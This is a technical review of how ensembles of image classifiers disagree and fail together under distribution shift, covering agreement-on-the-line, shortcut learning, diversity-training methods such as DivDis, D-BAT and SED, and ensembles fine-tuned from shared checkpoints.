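### Disagreement as an estimate of error

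Measuring accuracy off-distribution requires someone to label the new images. Disagreement needs no labels, and for networks of one design it provides much of the same information. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds and found that the share of test images on which the two disagreed was close to the error rate of either one. On CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, so error-normalised disagreement was typically between about 0.77 and 1.

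When the disagreement rate d equals the error rate e, the lower bound on joint failure, e − d/2, is e/2, so the two networks share at least half of their errors, however small e is. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images had an error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images when only their starting weights differed. Two such networks are both wrong on at least 18% of images, compared with 11% if their errors were independent.

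Jiang and colleagues prove that if an ensemble is calibrated, disagreement equals error on average over training runs. The ensemble's confidence in a class is the share of its members that choose that class, and the ensemble is calibrated if this share matches how often the class is correct. Suppose that for each photograph in a group, 80% of networks answer cat and 20% answer dog. Two networks picked at random disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the photographs. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the photographs show cats and 20% show dogs. A random network errs on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is 16% + 16% = 32%, the same as the disagreement.

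The proof also applies to unfamiliar data as long as the ensemble stays calibrated there, but checking calibration requires labels. If a shift makes the members confidently agree on a wrong answer, their error rises but their disagreement does not. Jiang and colleagues tested whether disagreement still matches error under shift using PACS, a dataset that shows the same seven classes as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

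### Agreement falls along the same line

This theorem concerns repeated runs of one training procedure, so it doesn't cover networks with different designs. For most pairs of such networks, agreement doesn't match accuracy. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a different regularity that does cover them. They tested at least 150 networks on each of seven shifts and 50 networks on ImageNetV2, and computed how often pairs agreed on familiar images and on shifted ones, using the probit scale for both. Wherever accuracy on shifted images was close to a linear function of accuracy on familiar images, the same was true of agreement, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

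| Shift | Slope: accuracy | Slope: agreement | Intercept: accuracy | Intercept: agreement | R²: accuracy | R²: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| fMoW-WILDS | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

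Of the six shifts with strong lines, only CIFAR-10.2 (another re-collected test set) had slopes that differed by more than chance would explain, at 0.768 for accuracy and 0.839 for agreement. This match between accuracy and agreement lines seems specific to neural networks. For other methods, such as random forests, agreement often fell along a line, but a different one from accuracy.

Baek and colleagues predict accuracy by fitting the agreement line on unlabelled shifted images, then applying its slope and intercept to each network's accuracy on familiar images. A refined version of this method was off by an average of 1.3 percentage points on both snow and fMoW-WILDS. Using a pair's agreement directly as its accuracy was off by 2.6 points on snow and 9.0 on fMoW-WILDS, so assuming that disagreement equals error works poorly for a mixed collection of networks.

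If the two lines were identical, the gap between a pair's agreement and its average accuracy on the probit scale would be multiplied by the slope of the line under shift, but would not change sign. Two networks that agree more often than they are right on familiar images would still do so on snowy ones. Disagreement does rise under shift, but by about as much as the rise in error predicts.

The theory for matching lines is much less complete than the theory for accuracy alone. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) studied random features models in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*. These are two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns and the first keeps its random starting weights. They predict a number instead of a class, so disagreement is the average squared difference between two predictions. If the networks have more hidden units than training examples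 and no penalty on large weights, disagreement on shifted data is an exact linear function of disagreement on familiar data as the width varies. The line for prediction error has the same slope but can have a different intercept.

If that intercept puts the error line above the disagreement line, some of the error that a shift adds is joint failure that never appears as disagreement, and a user who watches only disagreement will underestimate the damage. Lee and colleagues could prove only an approximate line when training penalized large weights, and there was no line when the networks had too few hidden units. Their result also fits the earlier finding that disagreement shrinks as networks grow. For models that share their training data, it approaches zero as width goes to infinity, because the random first layer stops affecting the predictions.

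### Where the lines break

Camelyon17-WILDS tests whether models can detect tumour in patches of breast tissue on slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy in-distribution ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. In Baek and colleagues' fits, the slopes for accuracy and agreement are similar, but the lines account for only about a quarter of the variation, so the similarity means little.

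Suppose someone pairs the models at the two ends of that range. They must disagree on at least 45% of the new hospital's patches, and they can both be wrong on at most 5%. The pair is excellent as measured by joint failure rate. But a user without labels sees only that the models disagree on nearly half of the patches, and can't tell which one still works. The familiar test set doesn't help, because both models scored 95% on it.

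On iWildCam-WILDS, where models identify animals in camera-trap photographs from new locations, Baek and colleagues found a moderate relationship for accuracy (slope 0.700) and a weaker one for agreement (slope 0.411). Miller and colleagues had found that pretrained models (R² = 0.881) followed a different trend on this task from models trained from scratch (R² = 0.536). Pretraining can thus change how accuracy responds to shift, whereas changing the architecture usually didn't. Later studies examine whether agreement lines also hold for models fine-tuned from pretrained weights.

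Baek and colleagues propose using the agreement line as a check, because if it is weak, accuracy may not follow a line either. However, when Lee and colleagues trained random features models on slides from one Camelyon17 hospital and tested them on slides from another, disagreement followed a line but error did not clearly follow one. They attribute this to a change in how the correct label depends on the image, which disagreement can't reflect because it is calculated without labels. The check worked for neural networks on the eight shifts that Baek and colleagues describe in detail, but it isn't guaranteed to work on others.

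Off-distribution accuracy can even fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause this, and they prove a lower bound on the off-distribution error of linear classifiers under these conditions. Shortcuts can have the same effect. In these cases, choosing the ensemble members with the best in-distribution test scores selects those that lose the most accuracy under the shift.

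### A backup on snowy images

The snow fits can be used to estimate how much a second network helps when both networks are 95% accurate on familiar CIFAR-10 images and agree on 95% of them. The 95% agreement is an assumption that is realistic for two seeds of one design, but pairs of different designs can agree more or less often. The probit of 95% is 1.645. The predicted probit accuracy on snow is therefore 0.762 × 1.645 − 0.289 = 0.964, or 83.3%. The predicted probit agreement is 0.766 × 1.645 − 0.266 = 0.994, or 84.0%.

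The networks misclassify 16.7% of snowy images and disagree on 16.0%. Both therefore fail on at least 16.7% − 8.0% = 8.7% of these images, compared with 2.8% if their errors were independent. On familiar images, both fail on at least 2.5%, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. Disagreement more than triples on snowy images, from 5% to 16%, but so does the minimum rate at which both networks fail.

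The true joint failure rates may be higher. If the two classifiers give the same wrong answer in only half of their joint failures, both fail on 3.3% of familiar images and 11.6% of snowy ones.

The same calculation applies to other pairs, whether their members are similar or different. If two members have the same error rate e and disagree on a share d of inputs, the second can correct at most d/(2e) of the first one's errors, which is half the error-normalised disagreement.

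| Pair (each network 95% accurate on familiar images) | Agreement on snowy images | Joint failure rate, familiar | Joint failure rate, snowy | Errors the second can correct, familiar | Errors the second can correct, snowy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on 97% of familiar images | 88.0% | at least 3.5% | at least 10.7% | at most 30% | at most 36% |
| Agree on 95% | 84.0% | at least 2.5% | at least 8.7% | at most 50% | at most 48% |
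| Agree on 92% | 79.1% | at least 1.0% | at least 6.3% | at most 80% | at most 62% |
| Independent errors on both kinds of image | 69.6% | 0.25% | 2.8% | 95% | 83% |

The less alike two networks are on familiar images, the better the second could serve as a backup on snowy ones, so comparing pairs before deployment is worthwhile. But this advantage narrows on snowy images. The pair that agrees on 92% of familiar images loses more of its corrective power than the others, and the same would happen to a pair with independent errors if it followed the agreement line. Two such networks would agree on 90.3% of familiar images and, according to the line, on 76.7% of snowy ones, well above the 69.6% expected if their errors remained independent. They would fail together on at least 5% of snowy images, nearly twice the independent rate. This is an extrapolation, since it assumes that an independent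 pair exists and follows the fitted line.

The snow fits pool all five levels of severity, so a user facing only heavy snow should expect worse results. The bound is less informative for milder shifts. On fMoW-WILDS, two hypothetical networks that are 60% accurate and agree on 60% of familiar images would fall to 53% accuracy and 55% agreement. They would both be wrong on at least 24% of the shifted images, compared with 22% if their errors were independent. The bound is too loose here to show whether their errors are related.

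### Whether mixing designs adds more

These lines describe single networks and pairs of networks. A mixed-architecture ensemble might still do better than its members' positions on the line suggest, if averaging different designs cancelled errors that appear only under shift. Researchers call a model effectively robust if it is more accurate off-distribution than the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles are effectively robust.

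They first found that deep ensembles were as accurate off-distribution as single models with the same in-distribution accuracy. The slopes and intercepts of the two trend lines differed by at most 1%. The same was true of the Brier score. They then built mixed ensembles from 137 CIFAR-10 models with 32 architectures and 78 ImageNet models that each had a different architecture. They sorted the models into bins by in-distribution accuracy and picked four at random from one bin for each ensemble, so that members had similar accuracy but often different designs. These mixed ensembles were not effectively robust either.

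Mixing designs can still help. An ensemble that beats its members on familiar images usually beats them on shifted images too, because accuracy on shifted images tends to rise with accuracy on familiar ones. But Abe and colleagues found that different designs bring no extra protection specific to unfamiliar images. However, they measured the accuracy of the averaged prediction, while a backup needs a low joint failure rate. They also selected members at random within each bin rather than looking for those that complement each other best.

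Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, generate a pool of networks with varied architectures and then choose the combination that performs best together. They report that the resulting ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than deep ensembles, including under shift, even when the individual members were weaker on average. This is compatible with Abe and colleagues' result, because a searched ensemble can beat a deep ensemble on both familiar and shifted images while both lie on the same line. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show whether the searched ensemble rises above the line.

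How members were trained may matter more than how they are built. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared ImageNet models that differed in settings, architecture, training method and training data. The more the training methods of two models diverged, the less correlated their errors were, and even a much less accurate model could improve a stronger one. Miller and colleagues' results point in a similar direction. On CIFAR-10.2, more than 1,000 models with different designs, all trained on CIFAR-10, fell on one line. Models that had learned from ImageNet and classified CIFAR-10 images without any further training followed a different line, on which the shift cost them less accuracy. Someone assembling a backup should therefore ask first what data each model learned from and by what method, and only then which architecture it uses. (Language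 models from different companies also make correlated errors, even though their developers train them separately.)

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, studied whether one can predict which inputs a set of models will disagree on. They used large pretrained vision models, including CLIP, trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2, trained without labels. For each ImageNet image, they found the 50 most similar training images according to each model's internal representation. They then measured how much one model's list overlapped with the others' lists, and trained a small network to predict this overlap from the first model's representation alone.

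Correlations between the predicted and measured overlaps ranged from 0.70 to 0.77 across six choices of the first model, so the predictions explained roughly half of the variation or slightly more. Models thus seem to diverge on particular kinds of input rather than at random, and one model's representation helps predict which inputs these are. If the method proves reliable under shift, a user could run one model and add the others only for inputs on which they are likely to differ.

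The overlap measures how similarly models represent an image, so two models can place it among different neighbours and still give it the same label. The predictor also can't identify shared mistakes, because models that represent an image in the same misleading way will have overlapping neighbour lists, and the predictor learns to rate that image as one on which they agree.

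## Networks that all learn the same shortcut

Training data often contain several features that predict the label, as in photographs where all the cows stand on grass. A network could use any or all of these features, but networks tend to rely on the simplest, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. If the simplest feature is a shortcut, retraining with a new seed, or even a new design, tends to produce another network that fails on the same inputs when the shortcut stops predicting the label.

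### How strongly networks prefer the simple feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. If one class lies above zero and the other below, one straight piece separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands along an axis, the boundary needs four pieces, and with seven bands it needs six.

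They also built images that each joined a handwritten digit (the simple part) to a CIFAR-10 photograph (the complex part). One class paired zeros with cars, and the other paired ones with trucks. Either part is nearly enough to tell the classes apart, and GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. But GoogLeNet and three other convolutional designs, trained on the joined images, all used only the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs between images left their accuracy perfect, while swapping the digits reduced it to about chance. Combining these four architectures in an ensemble would therefore have given no protection against this shortcut.

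On synthetic datasets, the networks' preference for simple features persisted when the optimiser, activation function or regularisation changed. Networks used only the simple feature even when 249 complex ones predicted the label equally well. Shah and colleagues also proved, for networks with one hidden layer, that training puts far more weight on a simple feature than on a slightly more complex one. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on the same synthetic data were vulnerable to essentially the same small perturbation because they all relied on the same feature.

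### When another seed helps and when it does not

Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on two synthetic datasets that differ in how many equally simple features they contain. In MS-5, all 50 features have five alternating bands, and each predicts the label perfectly. Networks trained from different random seeds relied on different features. The training set was small, so each network overfitted and got only about 75% of the test points right. Combining their predictions averaged out much of the overfitting.

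The noisy version of LMS-7 has one simple feature, along which a single cut separates the classes, and many seven-band features that predict the class perfectly. But for half of the data points, the simple feature falls in a narrow range around zero and carries no information about the class. A network that uses only this feature can classify the informative half correctly and guess right on half of the rest, for 75% accuracy. Every network used only this feature, learned essentially the same boundary and misclassified the same points.

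| Accuracy | MS-5 | Noisy LMS-7 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | about 75% | about 75% | 75% |
| Ensemble of 5 | about 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 10 | about 95% | 75% | 95% |

Shah and colleagues give the gains on MS-5 as roughly 15% and 20%, which are taken as percentage points in the table. The last column shows the accuracy of a majority vote among members that each err independently on 25% of inputs, with ties broken at random. If the gains are percentage points, the MS-5 networks gained about as much as independent members would. The LMS-7 networks gained nothing. Any two of them fail together on about 25% of inputs, compared with 6.25% if their errors were independent, and they hardly ever disagree.

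The two datasets differ in how many solutions are equally easy to learn. MS-5 has 50 equally simple features, while noisy LMS-7 has a single simplest one. Changing the seed can only change which of the equally easy solutions a network learns.

### Agreement after the shortcut breaks

If a shift gives each joined image a random digit, networks that use only the digit are right on half of the images. They still give the same answer on every image, so raw disagreement is zero and the joint failure rate is 50%. Two members with the same accuracy but independent errors would disagree on half of the images and fail together on a quarter. The rule that disagreement roughly equals error, which held for pairs of networks on ordinary test data, fails here.

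The members' confidence doesn't reveal the shift either. When Shah and colleagues randomised the simple feature, the networks' raw outputs kept their overall spread but were shuffled between the classes, so the networks stayed as confident as before. They note that methods that detect a shift from a network's outputs may fail for the same reason.

Starting weights can matter more if they already encode a complex feature. Shah and colleagues blended the weights of a network that had learned seven-band features with random weights, then trained the blend on data that also contained a simple feature. When the learned weights made up half or less of the blend, the trained network used only the simple feature. Even a network that started with all of the learned weights came to rely partly on the simple feature.

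These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens more widely. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) tests this on photographs. It uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds, and keeps only the training pictures in which the bird matches its background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks was 34.8% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, below the 50% that guessing would give. Choosing the better of the two networks using a few labelled pictures raised this only to 36.0%, which suggests that both had learned the background.

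Networks trained from different seeds do not always learn the same solution. As the previous section described, networks with equal in-distribution accuracy differed widely on Camelyon17, so on some real data training can evidently lead to several solutions.

### Training members to disagree

Since a new seed cannot move a network off a shared shortcut, several methods penalise members for agreeing. Lee and colleagues' DivDis trains one network with several output heads. Each head must classify the labelled training data correctly, while a penalty pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled images from the new setting towards statistical independence. Independence works better than complete disagreement, because a head that reverses another head's answers still uses the same feature.

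DivDis then selects the images on which the heads disagree most (16 by default), a person labels them, and DivDis keeps the head with the most correct answers. On the altered Waterbirds pictures, this raised worst-group accuracy from 34.8% to 82.4%. On Camelyon17, it reached 90.4% accuracy at the new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. Each training step takes about twice the time and memory of ordinary training.

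DivDis does less well on some other data. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while a rival method, Just Train Twice, reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it with labels for each group. Without those labels, Just Train Twice fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another, a method they call D-BAT. The first network trains normally. The second must fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on a set of unlabelled images. For two classes, the penalty on each of these images is

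−log(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the first network's probabilities for the two classes and q₁ and q₂ are the second network's. The sum in brackets is the probability that the two networks would choose different classes if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. If the first network gives 0.9 to one class, the penalty is 1.71 when the second network does the same and only 0.20 when it gives that class 0.1.

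The table shows how accurate the better of two D-BAT networks was after the shift. (Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles, and its baseline varied slightly between the two setups.)

| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, disagreeing on unlabelled test images | D-BAT, disagreeing on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to photograph | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
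| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Waterbirds (original version) | 86.0% | 88.7% | not reported |
| Office-Home | 50.4% to 51.7% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

One network in the pair is right on 73.3% of the joined images, so both fail together on at most 26.7%, compared with 50% for two ordinary networks that both use the digit. To benefit from this, a user needs to know which network to trust when they differ. Averaging the two is a weaker option, and on Camelyon17 the averaged pair scored 91.9%, slightly below its better member.

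Disagreement is also a poor sign of error when ensemble members are trained to disagree. Suppose DivDis makes two heads fully independent on a two-class task with equally common classes. The heads then disagree on about half of the new inputs, however accurate the better one is. If the better head is wrong on 10% of inputs, a user who investigates every disagreement checks about half of all inputs to look for those errors, and may still miss some of them.

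### Choosing the inputs for disagreement

D-BAT improved accuracy less when the disagreement images did not come from the test distribution. On the joined images, accuracy rose by 8 points instead of 23 when the disagreement images were photographs of frogs, cats and other classes that never appeared in training. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a bad choice of disagreement images can even create a new shortcut. If these images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second network can use the old shortcut on the training images and reverse its answer on the others. It then fits the training labels and disagrees with the first network without learning a new feature.

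The share of unlabelled images that break the shortcut also matters. Suppose half of the unlabelled photographs show animals on their usual ground and half show them on the wrong ground. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises the ground then agree on half of the photographs, as DivDis's penalty requires. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) shows that in a simple two-dimensional setting, DivDis finds the true feature only when the unlabelled data are balanced like this. On the same data, D-BAT learns the exact reverse of the shortcut, which contradicts the training labels, because its penalty applies to every image on which the networks agree.

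Trained networks failed less completely than this analysis predicts, since D-BAT improved on test images whose digits were random. But without labels, users can't check the balance of their own data, so they can't know in advance which penalty suits it.

### Forced disagreement on ImageNet

Both methods need a separate set of unlabelled images, and the computation they require rises steeply with the number of members. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) introduces SED, a method that addresses both problems. SED applies D-BAT's penalty to the training images themselves and gives more weight to those that are currently hard for the ensemble. In each step it compares only one random pair of members. For five members, this cut the time for one pass through the data from 585 seconds to 53.

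They also counted how many different answers five members give per image. For an ordinary deep ensemble on ImageNet images with the mildest level of corruption, the average was 1.09, where 1 means that all five agree. All five therefore agreed on at least 91% of the images. One network of this design misclassified 24.4% of such images, so if the five members were about equally accurate, they all gave the same wrong answer on at least 15%. Varying the training settings as well as the seed raised the average only to 1.11. These members share a frozen pretrained network and differ only in their last two layers, so networks trained separately from scratch would probably disagree more.

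SED can raise the number of distinct answers to the maximum of 5.00, but the ensemble that reached it was useless as a classifier. Its members also gave five different answers on ordinary ImageNet images, where its accuracy was 1.0%. Rubinstein and colleagues had selected it for detecting corrupted images, and it was the best at this of those they compared. A version they selected for detecting images of unfamiliar classes was more practical. It gave 1.36 distinct answers on ordinary images and 4.68 on iNaturalist photographs, with an accuracy of 82.9% compared with 85.4% for one network. Its AUROC on iNaturalist was 97.7%, while an ordinary ensemble with varied training settings reached 96.9% using its averaged confidence.

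A third use of SED is to make the averaged prediction more accurate after a shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, a single network classified 44.7% of images correctly, while SED ensembles of five and fifty networks reached 48.7% and 53.8%. The fifty-member ensemble lost between one and two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. When Rubinstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller pretrained network, ResNet-18, SED was no more accurate than an ordinary ensemble.

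Training ensemble members to disagree on the wrong inputs can reduce accuracy. DivDis classified 45.2% of ImageNet-R correctly when its members were trained to disagree on a different dataset, but only 41.8% when they were trained to disagree on ImageNet-R itself.

### Why forced diversity can harm large networks

These methods mostly apply their penalty to unlabelled or hard images. In the same 2023 study that favoured strong members over diverse ones, Abe and colleagues tested a more direct approach, rewarding members for differing on all of the training data. They trained 574 ensembles with four kinds of reward or penalty for diversity. Rewarding diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and did not significantly change another 29%. For three ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered accuracy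 from 71.49% to 70.16%. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.1, the re-collected test set.

Large networks are usually confident and right. When all members of an ensemble are confident in the right answer, they can differ only if at least one becomes less confident. If two members both give the correct class 0.99, the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.01. If one of them drops to 0.70, the loss rises to 0.17. Abe and colleagues found that when they rewarded diversity, most of the images on which it increased were ones that an ordinary ensemble already classified correctly. Small networks are wrong or unsure more often, so they can gain more from differing. Penalising diversity instead left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles performing as well as before or better.

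This is compatible with the gains of DivDis and D-BAT. Abe and colleagues note that earlier reports of significant gains involved small networks or additional training data. DivDis and D-BAT both use additional data, and they apply their penalty mainly to images where no label pushes the members towards the same answer. CIFAR-10.1 is also a mild shift that breaks no obvious shortcut, so a network that had learned a different feature would have had little chance to help. SED is an intermediate case because it reuses training images but concentrates on the hard ones. Like Abe and colleagues' ensembles, it can lose accuracy on ordinary images.

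A second network that is slightly worse on average can still be a useful backup if it is right when the first one's shortcut fails. Testing this requires comparing the two networks on labelled examples where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

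## Image classifiers fine-tuned from one checkpoint or from several

Ensembles fine-tuned from one checkpoint take less compute and are more common, so it matters how much a shared checkpoint reduces diversity and whether dataset shift removes what remains. This section measures diversity mainly by error-normalised disagreement. It also reports raw disagreement, that disagreement as a share of the independence baseline, and the lower bound on joint failure, to show what the main measure means for someone who wants a second model as a backup.

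### Why the networks stay close together

Networks that start from different random weights end in separate basins, which are regions of weight space where the loss is low throughout. If all members start from one checkpoint, the seed can change only the order of the training images, how they are randomly cropped and flipped, and the starting values of the new final layer (whose effect the next section covers). *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) reports that Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay in one basin.

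Researchers test for a shared basin by mixing the weights of two networks. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, every point on the straight line between them is a network of its own, with weights

(1 − t)·θ₁ + t·θ₂, for t between 0 and 1.

Two networks share a basin if the loss along the straight line between their weights never rises much above a linear interpolation between their two losses. Sadrtdinov and colleagues ran this test with accuracy instead of loss. For example, if two networks are each 84% accurate, there is no barrier between them if the network halfway along the line is also 84% accurate, but there is one if its accuracy is only 20%. For pairs of networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint, they found no significant barrier on either training or test images.

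Fine-tuning usually takes small steps for a short time, so the networks' weights stay close to the checkpoint. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, or training for longer moves them further away.

Two networks can give identical answers and still have a barrier between them, because reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes its weights but not its answers. Sadrtdinov and colleagues cite work suggesting that even networks trained from separate random weights share a basin once their units are matched up. The position of the weights therefore helps explain why ensemble members resemble one another, but measuring how much they do requires comparing their predictions.

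### One checkpoint against five

Sadrtdinov and colleagues used five ResNet-50 checkpoints pretrained on ImageNet with labels (supervised) and five pretrained on it without labels (self-supervised). The checkpoints in each group started from different random weights. They fine-tuned five networks from each checkpoint, then formed ensembles of five networks, either all from one checkpoint or one from each of the five in a group. Both kinds of ensemble draw on networks of the same quality, so a difference between them reflects how well the members complement each other.

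The table gives ensemble accuracy on ordinary test images. SUN-397 is a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene.

| Task | Pretraining | Same checkpoint | Separate checkpoints | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Supervised | 85.65% | 86.82% | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-supervised | 87.33% | 88.10% | 0.77 |
| SUN-397 | Supervised | 62.23% | 64.65% | 2.42 |
| SUN-397 | Self-supervised | 65.77% | 67.04% | 1.27 |
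| CIFAR-10 | Supervised | 97.52% | 97.69% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-supervised | 97.97% | 98.14% | 0.17 |

A single network with supervised pretraining was 84.47% accurate on CIFAR-100. Averaging five networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint added about 1.2 points, and averaging five from separate checkpoints added about twice as much. Varying the members' training settings helped both kinds of ensemble but did not close the gap. On SUN-397 with self-supervised pretraining, the best same-checkpoint ensemble with varied settings and image alterations reached 66.51%, below the 67.04% that separate checkpoints reached without any variation.

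### Disagreement on clean and corrupted images

Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested the networks under shift on CIFAR-100-C, the CIFAR-100 test images with 19 kinds of corruption. They published each network's accuracy and the error-normalised disagreement between members, averaged over all corruptions. The last three rows of the next table are this report's calculations from the first two rows, using the formulas that the opening section applied to separate checkpoints.

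| Supervised pretraining | Same checkpoint, clean | Same checkpoint, corrupted | Separate checkpoints, clean | Separate checkpoints, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of one network | 15.5% | 42.5% | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Error-normalised disagreement | 0.602 | 0.587 | 0.826 | 0.791 |
| Raw disagreement | 9% | 25% | 13% | 34% |
| Share of independence baseline | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
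| Joint failure rate | at least 11% | at least 30% | at least 9% | at least 26% |

The derived rows are approximate, but sharing a checkpoint clearly lowers diversity on every measure, on both clean and corrupted images. Corruption does not remove the remaining diversity among models that share a checkpoint. Their error-normalised disagreement fell by only 0.015, less than the spread between runs (about 0.02 on corrupted images), and their raw disagreement nearly tripled.

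Self-supervised pretraining showed the same pattern with a smaller gap. Error-normalised disagreement fell from 0.66 to 0.63 for models fine-tuned from one checkpoint and from 0.80 to 0.76 for models fine-tuned from separate ones. Calculated the same way as before, the share of the independence baseline rose from 0.36 to 0.40 for one checkpoint and from 0.43 to 0.48 for separate ones.

Disagreement can rise as a share of the independence baseline even if the networks have not become less alike. Suppose two members err and disagree only on hard images, and corruption makes 2.7 times as many images hard without changing how the members behave on them. Their error rate, raw disagreement and joint failure rate all rise 2.7-fold, and error-normalised disagreement stays the same. The independence baseline grows only about 2.3-fold, so disagreement rises as a share of it. The real networks come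 close to this, so corruption seems mostly to have given them more images of the kind they already got wrong together.

A second network can correct at most about 30% of the first one's errors if both were fine-tuned from one checkpoint, and about 40% if they were fine-tuned from separate ones. These limits are half the error-normalised disagreement, and they barely change when images are corrupted. But the networks make more errors on corrupted images, and the rate at which both fail is well above the 18% that independent errors would give.

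### Why leaving the basin costs accuracy

If one basin holds only similar networks, leaving it during training might produce more varied ones. Snapshot ensembling trains a network in cycles. Each cycle raises the learning rate sharply to move the network away from its current solution, lowers it until the network settles, and saves a copy. Five cycles give five members from one long run. When training starts from random weights, the method can collect members from several basins. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues started from a checkpoint, they could make the method leave the basin only by making the networks worse.

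With high learning rates and long cycles, each saved network was less accurate on test images than the one before, while accuracy on the training images stayed at its maximum or rose. The networks were overfitting the new task's small training set and losing what they had learned in pretraining. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suspect the main cause is that fine-tuning follows only the loss on the new task, which gives no information about which directions in weight space preserve what the network learned from ImageNet.

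Their own variant, StarSSE, limits the damage by fine-tuning one network normally and then starting every other member from it, so that no member moves further away with each cycle. The table compares StarSSE with the two ordinary kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-100 with supervised pretraining. StarSSE appears twice, once with the settings that gave the best ensemble on clean images and once with settings meant to push members out of the basin.

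| Members | Accuracy of one network, clean | Accuracy of one network, corrupted | Error-normalised disagreement, clean | Error-normalised disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint | 84.5% | 57.5% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| StarSSE, best settings | 84.6% | 56.8% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| StarSSE, strongest push | 83.0% | 55.3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Separate checkpoints | 84.5% | 57.5% | 0.83 | 0.79 |

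With the strongest push, members from one checkpoint disagreed as much as members from separate checkpoints, but each was about 1.5 points less accurate on clean images and 2 points less accurate on corrupted ones. Members from separate checkpoints avoid that loss because each stays near weights that already work well.

With its best settings, the StarSSE ensemble reached 86.30% accuracy on clean images, closing a little over half of the gap between ordinary same-checkpoint ensembles and ensembles built from separate checkpoints. On corrupted images, ordinary same-checkpoint ensembles did better than StarSSE. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute this to the lower accuracy of StarSSE's members on those images, since the members were still more diverse.

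Pulling the networks back toward the first fine-tuned one restores their accuracy, which supports this explanation. In the self-supervised experiments, snapshot ensembling with the strongest push gave an average member accuracy of 82.5% and an ensemble accuracy of 85.6%. A penalty on distance from the first fine-tuned network raised these to 85.7% and 87.3%, about the same as an ordinary same-checkpoint ensemble. A penalty on distance from the pretrained checkpoint, scaled by each weight's importance to the original task, had almost no effect. Neither penalty helped the networks find good solutions outside the basin. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave open whether such solutions can't be reached from a checkpoint or these methods search for them badly.

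However, average accuracy may not be the right test for a backup. For the strongest push in StarSSE, the same formula gives a joint failure rate of at least 27% on corrupted images, compared with at least 30% for ordinary same-checkpoint members. With self-supervised pretraining, the lower bounds are 27% and 28%. Weaker but more varied members might therefore fail together slightly less often under shift. This evidence is weak, because the spread between runs corresponds to about two percentage points in these bounds, and the true rates may not differ by the same amount as the bounds.

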